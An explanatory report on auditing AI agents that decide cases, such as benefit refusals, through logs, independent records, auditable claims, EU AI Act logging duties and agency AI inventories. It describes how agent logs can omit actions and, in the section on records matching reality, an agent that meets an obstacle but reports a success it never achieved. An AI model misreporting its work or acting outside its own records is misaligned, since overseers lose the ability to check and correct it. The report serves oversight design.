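# Checking AI decisions after the fact: when logs and controls are good enough to delegate

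## Delegating decisions to an AI system and checking them afterwards

An institution delegates to an AI system when it lets the system make or carry out decisions under its authority without a person approving each one first. For example, a bank might let software freeze suspicious accounts, or a public agency might let it grant or refuse applications. The institution then depends on what it can find out afterwards. After-the-fact review, called post-hoc monitoring in much of the technical literature, examines an AI system's actions once they have happened, using whatever records remain. A record, or log, stores what the system received, did and produced, with times and identities. A control is any rule, check or technical limit meant to prevent, detect or correct a wrong action.

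Since long before AI, offices have let junior staff decide routine cases and then checked a sample of the files. But an AI system can make thousands of decisions before anyone checks one, and the same fault can recur in all of them.

A hypothetical benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year and refuses 30,000 of them. All its numbers are invented. For each claim, someone must read the application, look up the household's income in a government register, apply the eligibility rules, write to the claimant and, if the claim is approved, order the payment. The office is considering letting an AI system do all of this alone. A wrong refusal denies a household money it is entitled to, and a wrong grant costs public money and may lead to a demand for repayment.

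### Three ways to use the same system

The office could use the system as an adviser, with a caseworker reading its recommendation and then deciding. The system could also prepare the decision, the letter and the payment order, and wait for a caseworker to approve them. The third option, and the only one that is delegation, is for the system to act alone while the office examines some or all of its decisions afterwards.

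The usual labels for these arrangements don't have fixed meanings. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses "human in the loop" where a person approves every consequential action before it runs, "on the loop" where a person watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in on exceptions, and "out of the loop" where the system acts alone with occasional guidance. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "AI-in-the-loop" where a person keeps the final decision, and "human-in-the-loop" where the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively. Under that second definition, a system with a human in the loop can still take many actions without approval. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's promise of a human in the loop unless the contract lists the actions that need approval.

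The same system can also need approval for some actions and not for others. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. A user might let the system read a calendar but require approval for each invitation. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines a public collection of agent designs and finds human approval in 36 percent of them, concentrated among actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect live systems. These are software developers' designs, so they are weak evidence about public agencies. But a benefit payment is both financial and external, so the office is considering removing approval from the kind of action for which those developers tend to keep it.

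Requiring a person to approve every decision takes a lot of staff time and may not be an effective check. At ten minutes a claim, approving 100,000 claims a year takes about 16,700 working hours. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. One of its products therefore shows the user the whole plan first and asks for approval once. That suits a programming job, where most of the judgement goes into the plan. It would do little for the benefits office, where the plan is the same for every claim and the mistakes happen in carrying it out. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* also cites an empirical study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily. A caseworker who clicks "approve" without reading has in practice delegated the decision, even though the file records a human approval.

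### The agent, its harness and its record

The office is considering an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Anthropic's definition adds that the model directs its own process instead of following a fixed script. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense software flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. No programmer wrote that step in advance, so a reviewer cannot tell from the program alone what the agent did on a given day.

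Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment (where the agent runs and what it can reach) and the harness. The harness matters most for later checking. It is the software that runs the agent, calls tools for it and usually writes its record. Usage varies here too. Anthropic has in mind mainly the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions that a harness must meet while the agent is running:

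- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface to tools;
- active management of what text enters and leaves the model's view;
- at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions.

For the benefits office, such a control could be a few lines of ordinary code that block any payment above the legal maximum, whatever the model outputs.

The harness affects how well the agent works. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, describes an early demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its score on a programming test from 48.1 to 95.1 percent. More recent tests also found different results when the harness varied and the task stayed the same. Liu concludes that an institution should evaluate the model and harness together. A good trial with one harness is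 therefore poor evidence of how the same model will perform in another.

The harness also determines which records a reviewer will have. The model only proposes a call to the income register, and the harness sends the query, receives the answer, passes it back to the model and writes the log entry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step among the standard functions of a harness. Whoever configures the harness therefore decides how much evidence the reviewer will have. Liu considers session retention, the storage of action histories and the choice of which actions need approval to be governance decisions as well as technical ones.

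Liu also points to a less obvious hazard in long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness replaces older material with a condensed version. If the vendor's method of condensing is opaque, the audit record is too, and a reviewer may be unable to tell what information the model had when it refused a claim.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, which sits between the model and its tools. For each call, Aegis stores the tool's name, the full arguments (the details the agent supplied), the output, the time and the result of a policy check. Such a record for one refused claim at the benefits office might look like this:

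| Time | Tool | Arguments | Output | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Case file | Claim 48213 | Application form: two adults, two children | Allowed |
| 09:14:05 | Income register | Claimant's identity number, last three months | 1,940 a month | Allowed |
| 09:14:09 | Eligibility calculator | Household of three, income 1,940 | Limit 1,900: not eligible | Allowed |
| 09:14:11 | Letter service | Refusal, "income above limit" | Sent | Allowed |

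Without the columns for arguments and outputs, the log would still list all four actions, but nobody could work out why the claimant was refused. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a log records a database call but not the query or the data returned, so a reviewer cannot reconstruct the action.

### Testing before release, blocking during operation, review afterwards

An institution can catch a wrong action at three points, with different information available at each. Nian and colleagues illustrate all three with one example, in which an agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

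Someone inspecting the code before release could have found that the email tool wrote no structured log, or that the query for customer records had no place for an approval step. But nobody can tell from code and settings what the agent will do on a particular day. Trial runs help, though Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that most such tests take place in controlled environments and that the same input can produce different outputs.

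During operation, a control can intercept the email, compare it with a data-handling rule, hold it for approval and write a protected record whatever the outcome. This is practical. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a test set, wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But 48 hand-picked attacks are a small test, and such a control stops only what its rules describe. In claim 48213, every step passed the policy check because the agent is allowed to open case files, query the register and send letters. Yet the form lists four people and the agent entered three. If the limit for four is 2,200, the refusal is wrong, and no permission rule would have caught the error.

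Afterwards, a reviewer has the whole case, time to think, other cases to compare it with and perhaps a complaint. For claim 48213, that is enough to find the missing child, but the letter has already gone out. A reviewer also cannot recover what nobody stored, or make a record trustworthy in retrospect if someone could have altered it. Nian and colleagues conclude that an institution needs all three occasions. Blocking and review depend on each other more than the division suggests, because the software that intercepts an action is also best placed to record it.

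### The people involved

The developer builds the model and sometimes the harness and tools. These often come from different companies, and each company may hold only part of a decision's history. The deploying institution, here the benefits office, chooses the settings, gives the agent its authority and answers for the result. The reviewer examines actions afterwards and may be a caseworker, a specialist team or another AI system that flags suspicious cases for people to read. An outside auditor, such as a national audit office, checks the institution, including whether its reviewers do their work. The auditor usually sees what the institution and its vendors hand over, so the quality of the audit depends partly on the parties being examined.

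Claimants also have evidence that no log contains, such as how many children they have and whether they sent the missing payslip. Someone whose claim is wrongly refused has a reason to complain, if they understand the letter and have the energy to appeal, but someone whose claim is wrongly granted has little reason to write in. An office that relied on complaints would therefore hear about some of its errors among the 30,000 refusals and almost none among the 70,000 grants.

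### One question in four parts

Can the office justify letting the agent decide alone? As far as records and review go, the answer depends on four things:

1. Does a record exist for the agent's activity?
2. Does the record match what happened?
3. Does review find the wrong decisions?
4. Does someone repair the harm in time?

Each of the four can go wrong while the other three are in order. Suppose the main system fails one night and a backup process decides 2,000 claims without logging them. The existing records are accurate, the reviewers are skilled and corrections are quick, but nobody can check the 2,000 decisions that were never logged.

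Or suppose every claim has a record, but some of the records are false. For example, the income register times out, but the agent reports that it checked the claimant's income and found it above the limit. De Macedo treats this kind of failure, in which an agent meets an obstacle and reports a success that never happened, as the practical reason for building controls around a model. The log can look normal, so to find the fault the office needs a second writer, a party or component outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. In this case, the register's own list of the queries it answered would be enough.

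Claim 48213 could be a failure of review alone. The record is complete and accurate, and it shows the mistake, but a reviewer who checks only whether 1,940 exceeds 1,900 will approve the decision. If a better reviewer finds eight months later that a child was left out, the office can pay the arrears but cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

The losses at each step also multiply. Suppose that the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 claims in a year and that 90 percent of them, or 900, leave a record. If 95 percent of those records are accurate, and an inaccurate record hides the error, 855 errors can be found. A review that catches 60 percent of these finds 513. If the office corrects 80 percent of those in time, about 410 people get an adequate remedy and 590 do not, unless an appeal reaches the office by another route. Even a perfect reviewer would raise the 410 only to 684, leaving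 316 people without a timely remedy.

Nian and colleagues divide the problem differently. They say a sound audit needs evidence of the action, its context, its compliance with policy, the party responsible and the integrity of the record, and they too argue that each of these can fail separately. Their conditions bear mostly on the first two parts of the office's question. They treat the delay between a violation and its discovery as a measure of audit quality, and state that a system can count as auditable even when the delay is long. That is reasonable for a definition of auditability, but the benefits office needs more before it delegates, because a claimant can lose a home before anyone discovers an error in an auditable system.

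The four parts are separate, but a failure in an early one can distort the figures for a later one. If reviewers read 500 logged refusals and find five wrong, the office can estimate a 1 percent error rate for logged refusals. That estimate does not cover any refusals that went unlogged on the night the backup process ran.

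## State the claims and the records that would settle them

Suppose the benefits office tells its ministry that "our agent is monitored". That would be true if software screened every refusal letter before it went out, and also if a manager glanced at a dashboard on Fridays. The ministry cannot check the statement, because nobody has said what evidence would count against it. The office could replace it with narrower ones:

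- Every refusal the agent sent in March has an entry in the log.
- For each of those refusals, the income in the log is the income the register returned.
- A caseworker read every flagged refusal within two working days.
- Whenever the office found a refusal to be wrong, it paid the arrears within two weeks.

These claims need different evidence. The agent's log can't show when a household received its arrears, for instance, but the payment system can.

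### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what such a statement needs. A claim about an AI agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy, and which version of it;
2. the actions and the period the claim covers;
3. the records required, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
4. the decision rule, which fixes in advance what evidence leads to what verdict.

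The parties have to settle all four before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise, an office that has already seen its March log could leave a bad week out of the period or reinterpret the policy to fit what the agent did. The claim should name who writes the records because a record's value as evidence depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

Zhao adapts this from professional assurance work. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for such work, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence can be obtained before accepting a job. The claim "Our agent is safe" would fail that check before any logs were examined.

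Zhao defines three verdicts for claims of the form "every action of this kind met this policy", which are common for agents. The claim is contradicted when the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is the absence of something, such as an approval, the record where it should appear must be complete for the period. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each one conforms. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

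### The email case

Zhao constructed a case to show how the verdicts work. A firm uses an agent that summarises the documents in a folder and emails them to outside parties. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". That statement doesn't specify a policy, period or record, so Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

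P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, a permission that a separate authorization server issues. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a value computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

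Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server lists the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists the deliveries.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's promise because it leaves out emails without attachments, even though the text of an email can disclose as much as a file. Anyone who receives an auditable claim should therefore compare its scope with the original statement, because a firm could make its claim easy to support by leaving out the risky actions.

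Suppose first that the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows an approval step and permission to email any address, though the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The firm would do well to restrict that permission. But the configuration shows only what the agent could do, not which emails it sent, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

The auditor then obtains the three logs and checks an email from 4 March. The agent's log lists a grant, and the authorization server's log shows that a user approved it at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later and independently computed a matching hash. The email met P-7, but this finding covers only that email.

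On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its log records that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window but does not identify a grant. The gateway's log records the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. These records contradict the March claim. A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict establishes only that the email broke P-7, and the user may well have wanted to send the file.

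A third email also has no recorded grant, but the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration, so a grant may have existed. The auditor therefore classifies the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, and reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

Finally, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Without a record of which program sent the fourth email, this case is also undecidable.

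The firm can use the undecidable verdicts to work out what to change. It should put a shared reference number on every email so that the three logs can be matched, and have the gateway record which program sent each one. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty in the meantime. In the benefits office it would fall on the household, which cannot prove what the agent did or failed to check. The office could avoid this by letting a refusal stand only if the office can produce the register's answer. If it lost the answer, nobody would know whether the agent had checked the income, but the refusal still would not stand.

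### Why contradiction is easier than support

If one email in March broke P-7, the claim "every email met P-7" is false. Showing that the claim is true is harder, because the records must include every in-scope email the agent sent, and all of them must conform. The agent's own log cannot establish that the records are complete.

Zhao proves this in a model where the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. In one possible history of March, the agent sent emails a and b, both with valid grants. In another, it also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so a checker who has only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported"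 would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

The gateway's list distinguishes the two histories because c appears on it. Together with a complete list of grants, it contradicts the claim. More generally, if a violation could have happened without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". Signing the log does not help, since an omitted email never enters it.

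A similar result applies when the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, such as the recipient or the amount. Independent records must then show that a person approved those details. For the benefits office, a caseworker's click stored only by the agent's own interface could not support the claim that a caseworker approved a refusal.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful for AI agents, which sometimes report steps they did not take. The impossibility results hold without this assumption, because even more histories would then fit the same log, but the verdict of "contradicted" becomes weaker. In the press email case, the agent's own entry ties the delivery to the agent rather than to a person using its account. If that entry could be false, the auditor would need the gateway to identify the sender in this case too.

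These conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway that some emails can bypass would not be enough. Zhao has not tried the method on a running agent. Zhao says a proper test would plant known violations among complete records, delete some fields and logs, and count how often checkers reached the right verdict.

For the benefits office, the bigger difficulty is the word "every". One bad case among 30,000 refusals contradicts a claim about all of them. That standard suits errors that must never happen, such as a payment above the legal maximum or a refusal without any income check. It is too strict for accuracy, since no office decides every case correctly. Zhao's verdicts leave out sampling and materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters), but the definition of an auditable claim allows other decision rules. The office could claim that no more than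 1 percent of its March refusals were wrong, provided it sets beforehand how it will draw the sample, who will judge the cases and how much uncertainty it will accept. To support that claim, it would still need a complete list of refusals to sample from.

Claims about the quality of a monitoring tool need the same care. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built. One of its tests covers methods for flagging agents whose configuration gives them more access than their task needs, using 1,187 configurations from six sources. One set of rules reaches an overall F1 of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, but flagging every configuration scores 0.601. By source, the rules range from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of the six they do slightly worse than flagging everything. On another source, a method that looks only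 at the order of the declarations scores 1.000, so a high score there reflects how the data were assembled. A vendor's statement that its monitor "scores 0.65" is therefore of little use to the office unless it names the version, the data and a trivial method for comparison.

### Five dimensions of a usable record

A well-drafted claim is still undecidable if the records lack what the decision rule needs. Nian and colleagues, whose group includes Zhao, offer a way to examine the records themselves. They attach measures to the five kinds of evidence that they consider necessary for an audit:

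| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required fields recoverable for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; total amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | Share of policies decidable from the record; time from violation to finding |
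| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Four protection levels, from none to digitally signed entries; time needed to verify them |

Under their definition, a run is auditable when seven of these measures meet thresholds that the institution sets for its own use. The time to a finding, the average chain length and the verification time have no threshold.

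If all claims involve the same number of actions, the backup process's 2,000 unlogged claims reduce the share of recorded actions to 98 percent. If each entry should have five fields but always lacks the tool's output, 80 percent of the required fields are recoverable. The 98 percent average can mislead, because the missing actions all come from the backup process and may share the same fault.

Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around an action, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers. Suppose the eligibility calculator first returned "eligible" for a household of four, and the agent then ran it again with three people and refused the claim. A log of only the second run would omit the earlier result. Nian and colleagues find that current tools rarely represent such phases. Their measure compares the record with the phases that occurred, but they acknowledge that a log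 with no approval in it doesn't show whether the approval never happened or went unrecorded. Markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this.

When the agent passes work to other components, the log needs to show which component did what. If a vendor's document reader turned "two children" into one and the log names only the agent, the office will try to fix the agent instead of the document reader.

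Policy checkability gives the most useful formal result, though Nian and colleagues call it "not a deep result". Every machine-checkable policy needs certain fields, and if one is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, the policy is undecidable from the log, however many events it contains. The log of claim 48213 holds both the form's contents and the calculator's input, so a checker can compare the household sizes. If the harness had stored only "form opened", the rule that the agent must use the household size on the form would be undecidable for all 100,000 claims.

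A log can have such omissions even if it complies with a technical standard. The IETF draft on agent identity requires an audit record to contain at least seven fields. According to Zhao, these include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could contain all seven fields and still be useless for checking P-7.

The result applies only to rules that software can check from stored fields, such as "no refusal without a register query". It doesn't cover a requirement that the letter explain the refusal in terms the claimant can understand, or a duty to consider all relevant circumstances. To make a claim about either of those, the office would need people to judge a set of cases, and their written judgements would become part of the evidence.

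Nian and colleagues give no guidance on thresholds. They have not fully audited any deployed system, and their supporting experiments use tools they built themselves. So the framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a pass mark. They have turned it into an "Auditability Card", with questions for a supplier about what the system records under each dimension and what happens when logs go missing. The office could put those questions in its tender.

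### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require some recording for high-risk systems. The benefits agent would normally count as high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, these logs must help identify emerging risks and substantial changes to the system, allow the provider to follow the system after release, and let the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer here is the benefits office.

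The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a benefits agent, so it does not specify whether the log must contain the household size.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

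Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the vendor runs the harness and stores the log, the office may have little to keep under Article 26(6) and would depend on the vendor for evidence about the office's own decisions. The office should therefore settle access to the log in the contract.

Six months would also be too short for claim 48213 if a reviewer noticed the missing child only after eight months. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so six months is not automatically enough. Logs from a system that refuses benefits should arguably be kept for at least as long as a household can appeal.

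None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. The general date had been 2 August 2026. Article 111(2) also contains a grace period, so an office that buys a system already on the market should check whether the system qualifies.

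### The standards that would fill in the detail

Two technical standards are meant to add detail to Article 12, but neither was final by the end of September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging and includes a model of the information to store. The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one fits it to the AI Act.

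Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had been at stage 50.20, within the final-draft phase, since 28 August 2026. The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 opened on 28 May 2026, and the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), lists 27 July as the close of voting. Zhao found the draft marked "Under Approval" on 29 September. CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for that standard, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, providers will have about six months to work with the finished texts before the Annex III duties begin.

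A provider that complies with a standard is presumed to conform with the law only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. CEN still lists prEN 18229-1 as not harmonised.

The drafts improve on the text of Article 12. According to VDE, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for logging during routine operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene. It covers failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations, the phases that Nian and colleagues found missing from most tools. But it doesn't prescribe a fixed set of fields, so a provider could follow it and still omit the one the benefits office needs.

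The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 is stricter than the Act on retention. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so an eviction after a wrong refusal may well qualify as irreversible harm. The logs would then have to last until that harm could be identified and attributed, even if this took longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

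### Privacy limits on what the office may keep

The records needed to check a refusal also describe a household's income, children and perhaps illnesses. EU data protection law requires an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit record can conflict with these requirements. They suggest recording selectively, redacting, restricting access, or storing cryptographic proofs in place of the data, but they have not established which of these leaves enough information for an audit.

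According to VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, logs should include user identities only where privacy permits, and only logs required by regulation or other law should be stored long term. Each organisation must decide who may read, write and delete entries. Outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

A decision rule written in advance shows which fields the office needs, and Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only those. To check the income rule, the office needs the claim number, the household size on the form and in the calculation, the income figure and the times, but not a second copy of the payslips or of a claimant's description of an illness.

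If the office deletes that paragraph everywhere, nobody can later check whether the agent took the illness into account. The office should decide which claims it wants to be able to check before it sets its deletion schedule. Independent records also reduce privacy, since the income register's list of queries shows which households have applied for benefits.

### Whether Article 12 logging is enough

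A provider might object that this goes beyond what the law requires, since Article 12 already mandates automatic logs, the standards will supply the detail, and a public office should be able to rely on a compliant system. This objection has some merit. A compliant system will produce evidence that many current agents do not, and prEN 18229-1 ties the choice of events to log to an analysis of the system's risks. A careful provider of a benefits system could conclude from that analysis that household size should be logged.

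Zhao replies that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a given claim, or who or what must write them. Zhao had not read either logging standard, so the reply does not establish whether they fill this gap. The European draft suggests that they will not fill it completely. It describes traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the system's own logs to verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Under the draft, a competent authority or the provider does the verifying.

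Claim 48213 would pass both checks, because the agent was the released version and its purpose is to refuse claims over the income limit. But the agent used the wrong household size. So Article 12 logs may be good evidence that the office ran the system it bought, but they may not show whether the system treated a household correctly.

They also come from the system itself. Zhao's result about the two histories fully applies to them, because a refusal that the harness never logged leaves the log unchanged. The law allows the office to obtain the letter service's list and compare it with the log, but Article 12 does not require this. The office should treat a compliant log as one of the records it needs and specify the others itself.

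### A claim for the benefits office

The office wants to tell its ministry that "the agent checks every household's income before refusing a claim". Here is that statement as an auditable claim, in a form close to Zhao's worksheet and with invented details:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refusal rule R-1, version 2. Before a refusal letter goes out, the income register must have answered a query about the claimant covering the last three months. The eligibility calculation must use the income in that answer and the household size on the application form. |
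| Actions and period | Every refusal letter the agent sent from 1 to 31 March 2028 |
| Records and writers | List of letters, with the program that submitted each (the mailing contractor); queries and answers (the register's operator); application forms (the claims portal); calculation inputs (the team that runs the calculator); the agent's log (the harness). All carry the claim number. |
| Contradicted if | The records show one refusal by the agent with no earlier answer in a complete register log, or with a different income or household size in the calculation |
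| Supported if | The mailing contractor's list is complete, no refusal letter can bypass it, and every letter from the agent matches an earlier register answer, the form and the calculation |
| Otherwise | Undecidable; the auditor names the missing record and the office reopens the affected refusals |
| Retention | Until the last date on which the household can appeal, and never less than six months |
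| Out of reach | Whether the form and the register were correct; whether the claimant understood the letter |

If claim 48213 falls in that month, it contradicts the claim being audited, because the contractor's list includes the agent's letter, and the form lists four people but the calculator received three. That case is enough for the verdict, although the office would want to look for other households with the same error. Without such a case, the auditor would have to match all of the month's refusals, about 2,500 at the office's usual rate, to find the claim supported. If the backup process had sent some of the letters under the agent's account, and the contractor had not recorded which program submitted them, the auditor could not tell which letters were in scope, and the claim would be undecidable.

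The claim does not cover wrongly granted benefits, for which the office would need a similar claim based on the payment system's records. It also does not cover applications the agent never answered, because no letter went out. To find those, the auditor would have to start from the portal's list of submitted forms.

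## Measure how much of the system's activity is recorded

Coverage is the share of relevant systems, actions or decisions that a record or review reaches. For decisions:

coverage = relevant decisions with a record ÷ all relevant decisions

The benefits office can get the top number by counting the claims in its log. The bottom number has to come from outside the log, preferably from a system that records decisions for another purpose, such as the mailing contractor's list of letters or the payment system's list of orders. If the office took both numbers from the log, coverage would always be 100 percent, even in a year when the harness failed to log a tenth of the decisions.

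The office should match these lists claim by claim. If it only compared totals, 100,000 decisions and 100,000 log entries would look like full coverage, even if 2,000 decisions had no entry and 2,000 entries were duplicates.

Decisions can be missing from the logs because nobody listed the system that made them, the system ran in a setting that nobody monitors, or a monitored system failed to write an entry. Suppose AI systems decide 100,000 claims for the office in a year. A branch has bought its own agent, which decides 3,000 claims but isn't on head office's list of AI systems. The backup process decides another 2,000 without monitoring. In the main system, the harness drops the entries for 3,000 claims when its storage fills up.

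| Level | Decisions reached | Share of the level above |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions by AI | 100,000 | |
| Made by a listed system | 97,000 | 97% |
| Made in a monitored setting | 95,000 | 98% |
| Left a record | 92,000 | 97% |

The people responsible for each level could truthfully report 97 or 98 percent coverage, but only 92 percent of the office's decisions are covered. Anyone who receives a coverage figure should therefore ask what it is a percentage of.

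### Which AI systems the institution has

US federal agencies generally have to list their uses of AI every year, so auditors can compare the lists with what the agencies run. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) list in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). The IRS listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Some of that growth came from late listing, because the IRS had started 43 of the uses before August 2022 but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began work on a tool that looks for insider threats, but it did not list the tool until June 2025.

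GAO's auditors also looked for missing entries by reading documents and interviewing officials. The omissions they found involved AI that came with a contract, AI used in law enforcement, or both. One contractor, ID.me, used AI to verify taxpayers' identities, and the IRS officials managing the contract said they had not known. The criminal investigation unit had left out contracted tools that gather online information to build cases, and it planned to submit seven more uses.

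If all seven were active in June 2025, the list covered at most 126 of 133 uses, or about 95 percent. The true figure could be lower, because the IRS had not yet examined thousands of contracting documents for AI, and any unlisted uses found there would raise the total.

Counting systems also gives a translation tool the same weight as a tool that helps build criminal cases. Federal guidance presumes several kinds of law enforcement AI to be high-impact, so the 5 percent figure probably understates the importance of the IRS's omissions. GAO and the IRS also disagreed about how to count one tool that had a single entry. The IRS first used it to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to select audits for noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries, but IRS officials considered it a single use.

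An annual list can also go out of date quickly. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief AI officer cited 139 approved uses, while the inventory posted that January listed 50. A spokesperson said later approvals would appear in the next annual list, so timing may explain much of the gap. But anyone relying on the January list would have known about only 36 percent of the approved uses.

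The Small Business Administration published no inventories from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk (2026). Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, all of which the agency described as in early development, so there may have been little to report in the earlier years. The Department of Defense is exempt from the inventory requirement, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI, but it does keep a count. Its officials told GAO that it had 378 uses as of February 2026.

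In an earlier review of the fiscal year 2022 lists, GAO found that five of 20 agencies had provided comprehensive information and the other 15 had submitted lists with gaps or errors. By contrast, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information. But that finding covers only the listed systems, and an agency can complete every entry and still leave systems out.

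Unapproved tools are harder to count. A caseworker might paste an application into a free chatbot on her own phone. An auditor would have no contract to read and no responsible official to interview, so the methods GAO used at the IRS would probably miss this. The office could check network traffic to AI services, search expense claims and survey staff anonymously.

Comparing two such searches can give a rough idea of how many tools both missed. Suppose a search of contracts and expenses finds 40 tools, a search of network traffic finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The contract search found 24 of the 30 tools in the traffic, or 80 percent. If it found the same share of all tools, there are about 50. The two searches together found 46, so they missed about four. This assumes that a tool missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both searches miss a free chatbot on a private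 phone, so the real number is probably higher.

### Which settings are monitored

A listed system may run in several settings, such as a public website, an internal tool, a test environment and a nightly backup, and the institution may monitor only some of them. In GAO's October 2026 review of the Department of Defense, ten components each answered questions about one selected use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten selected cases can't give a rate for the whole department, but they show that a system can be listed without anyone being sure it is monitored.

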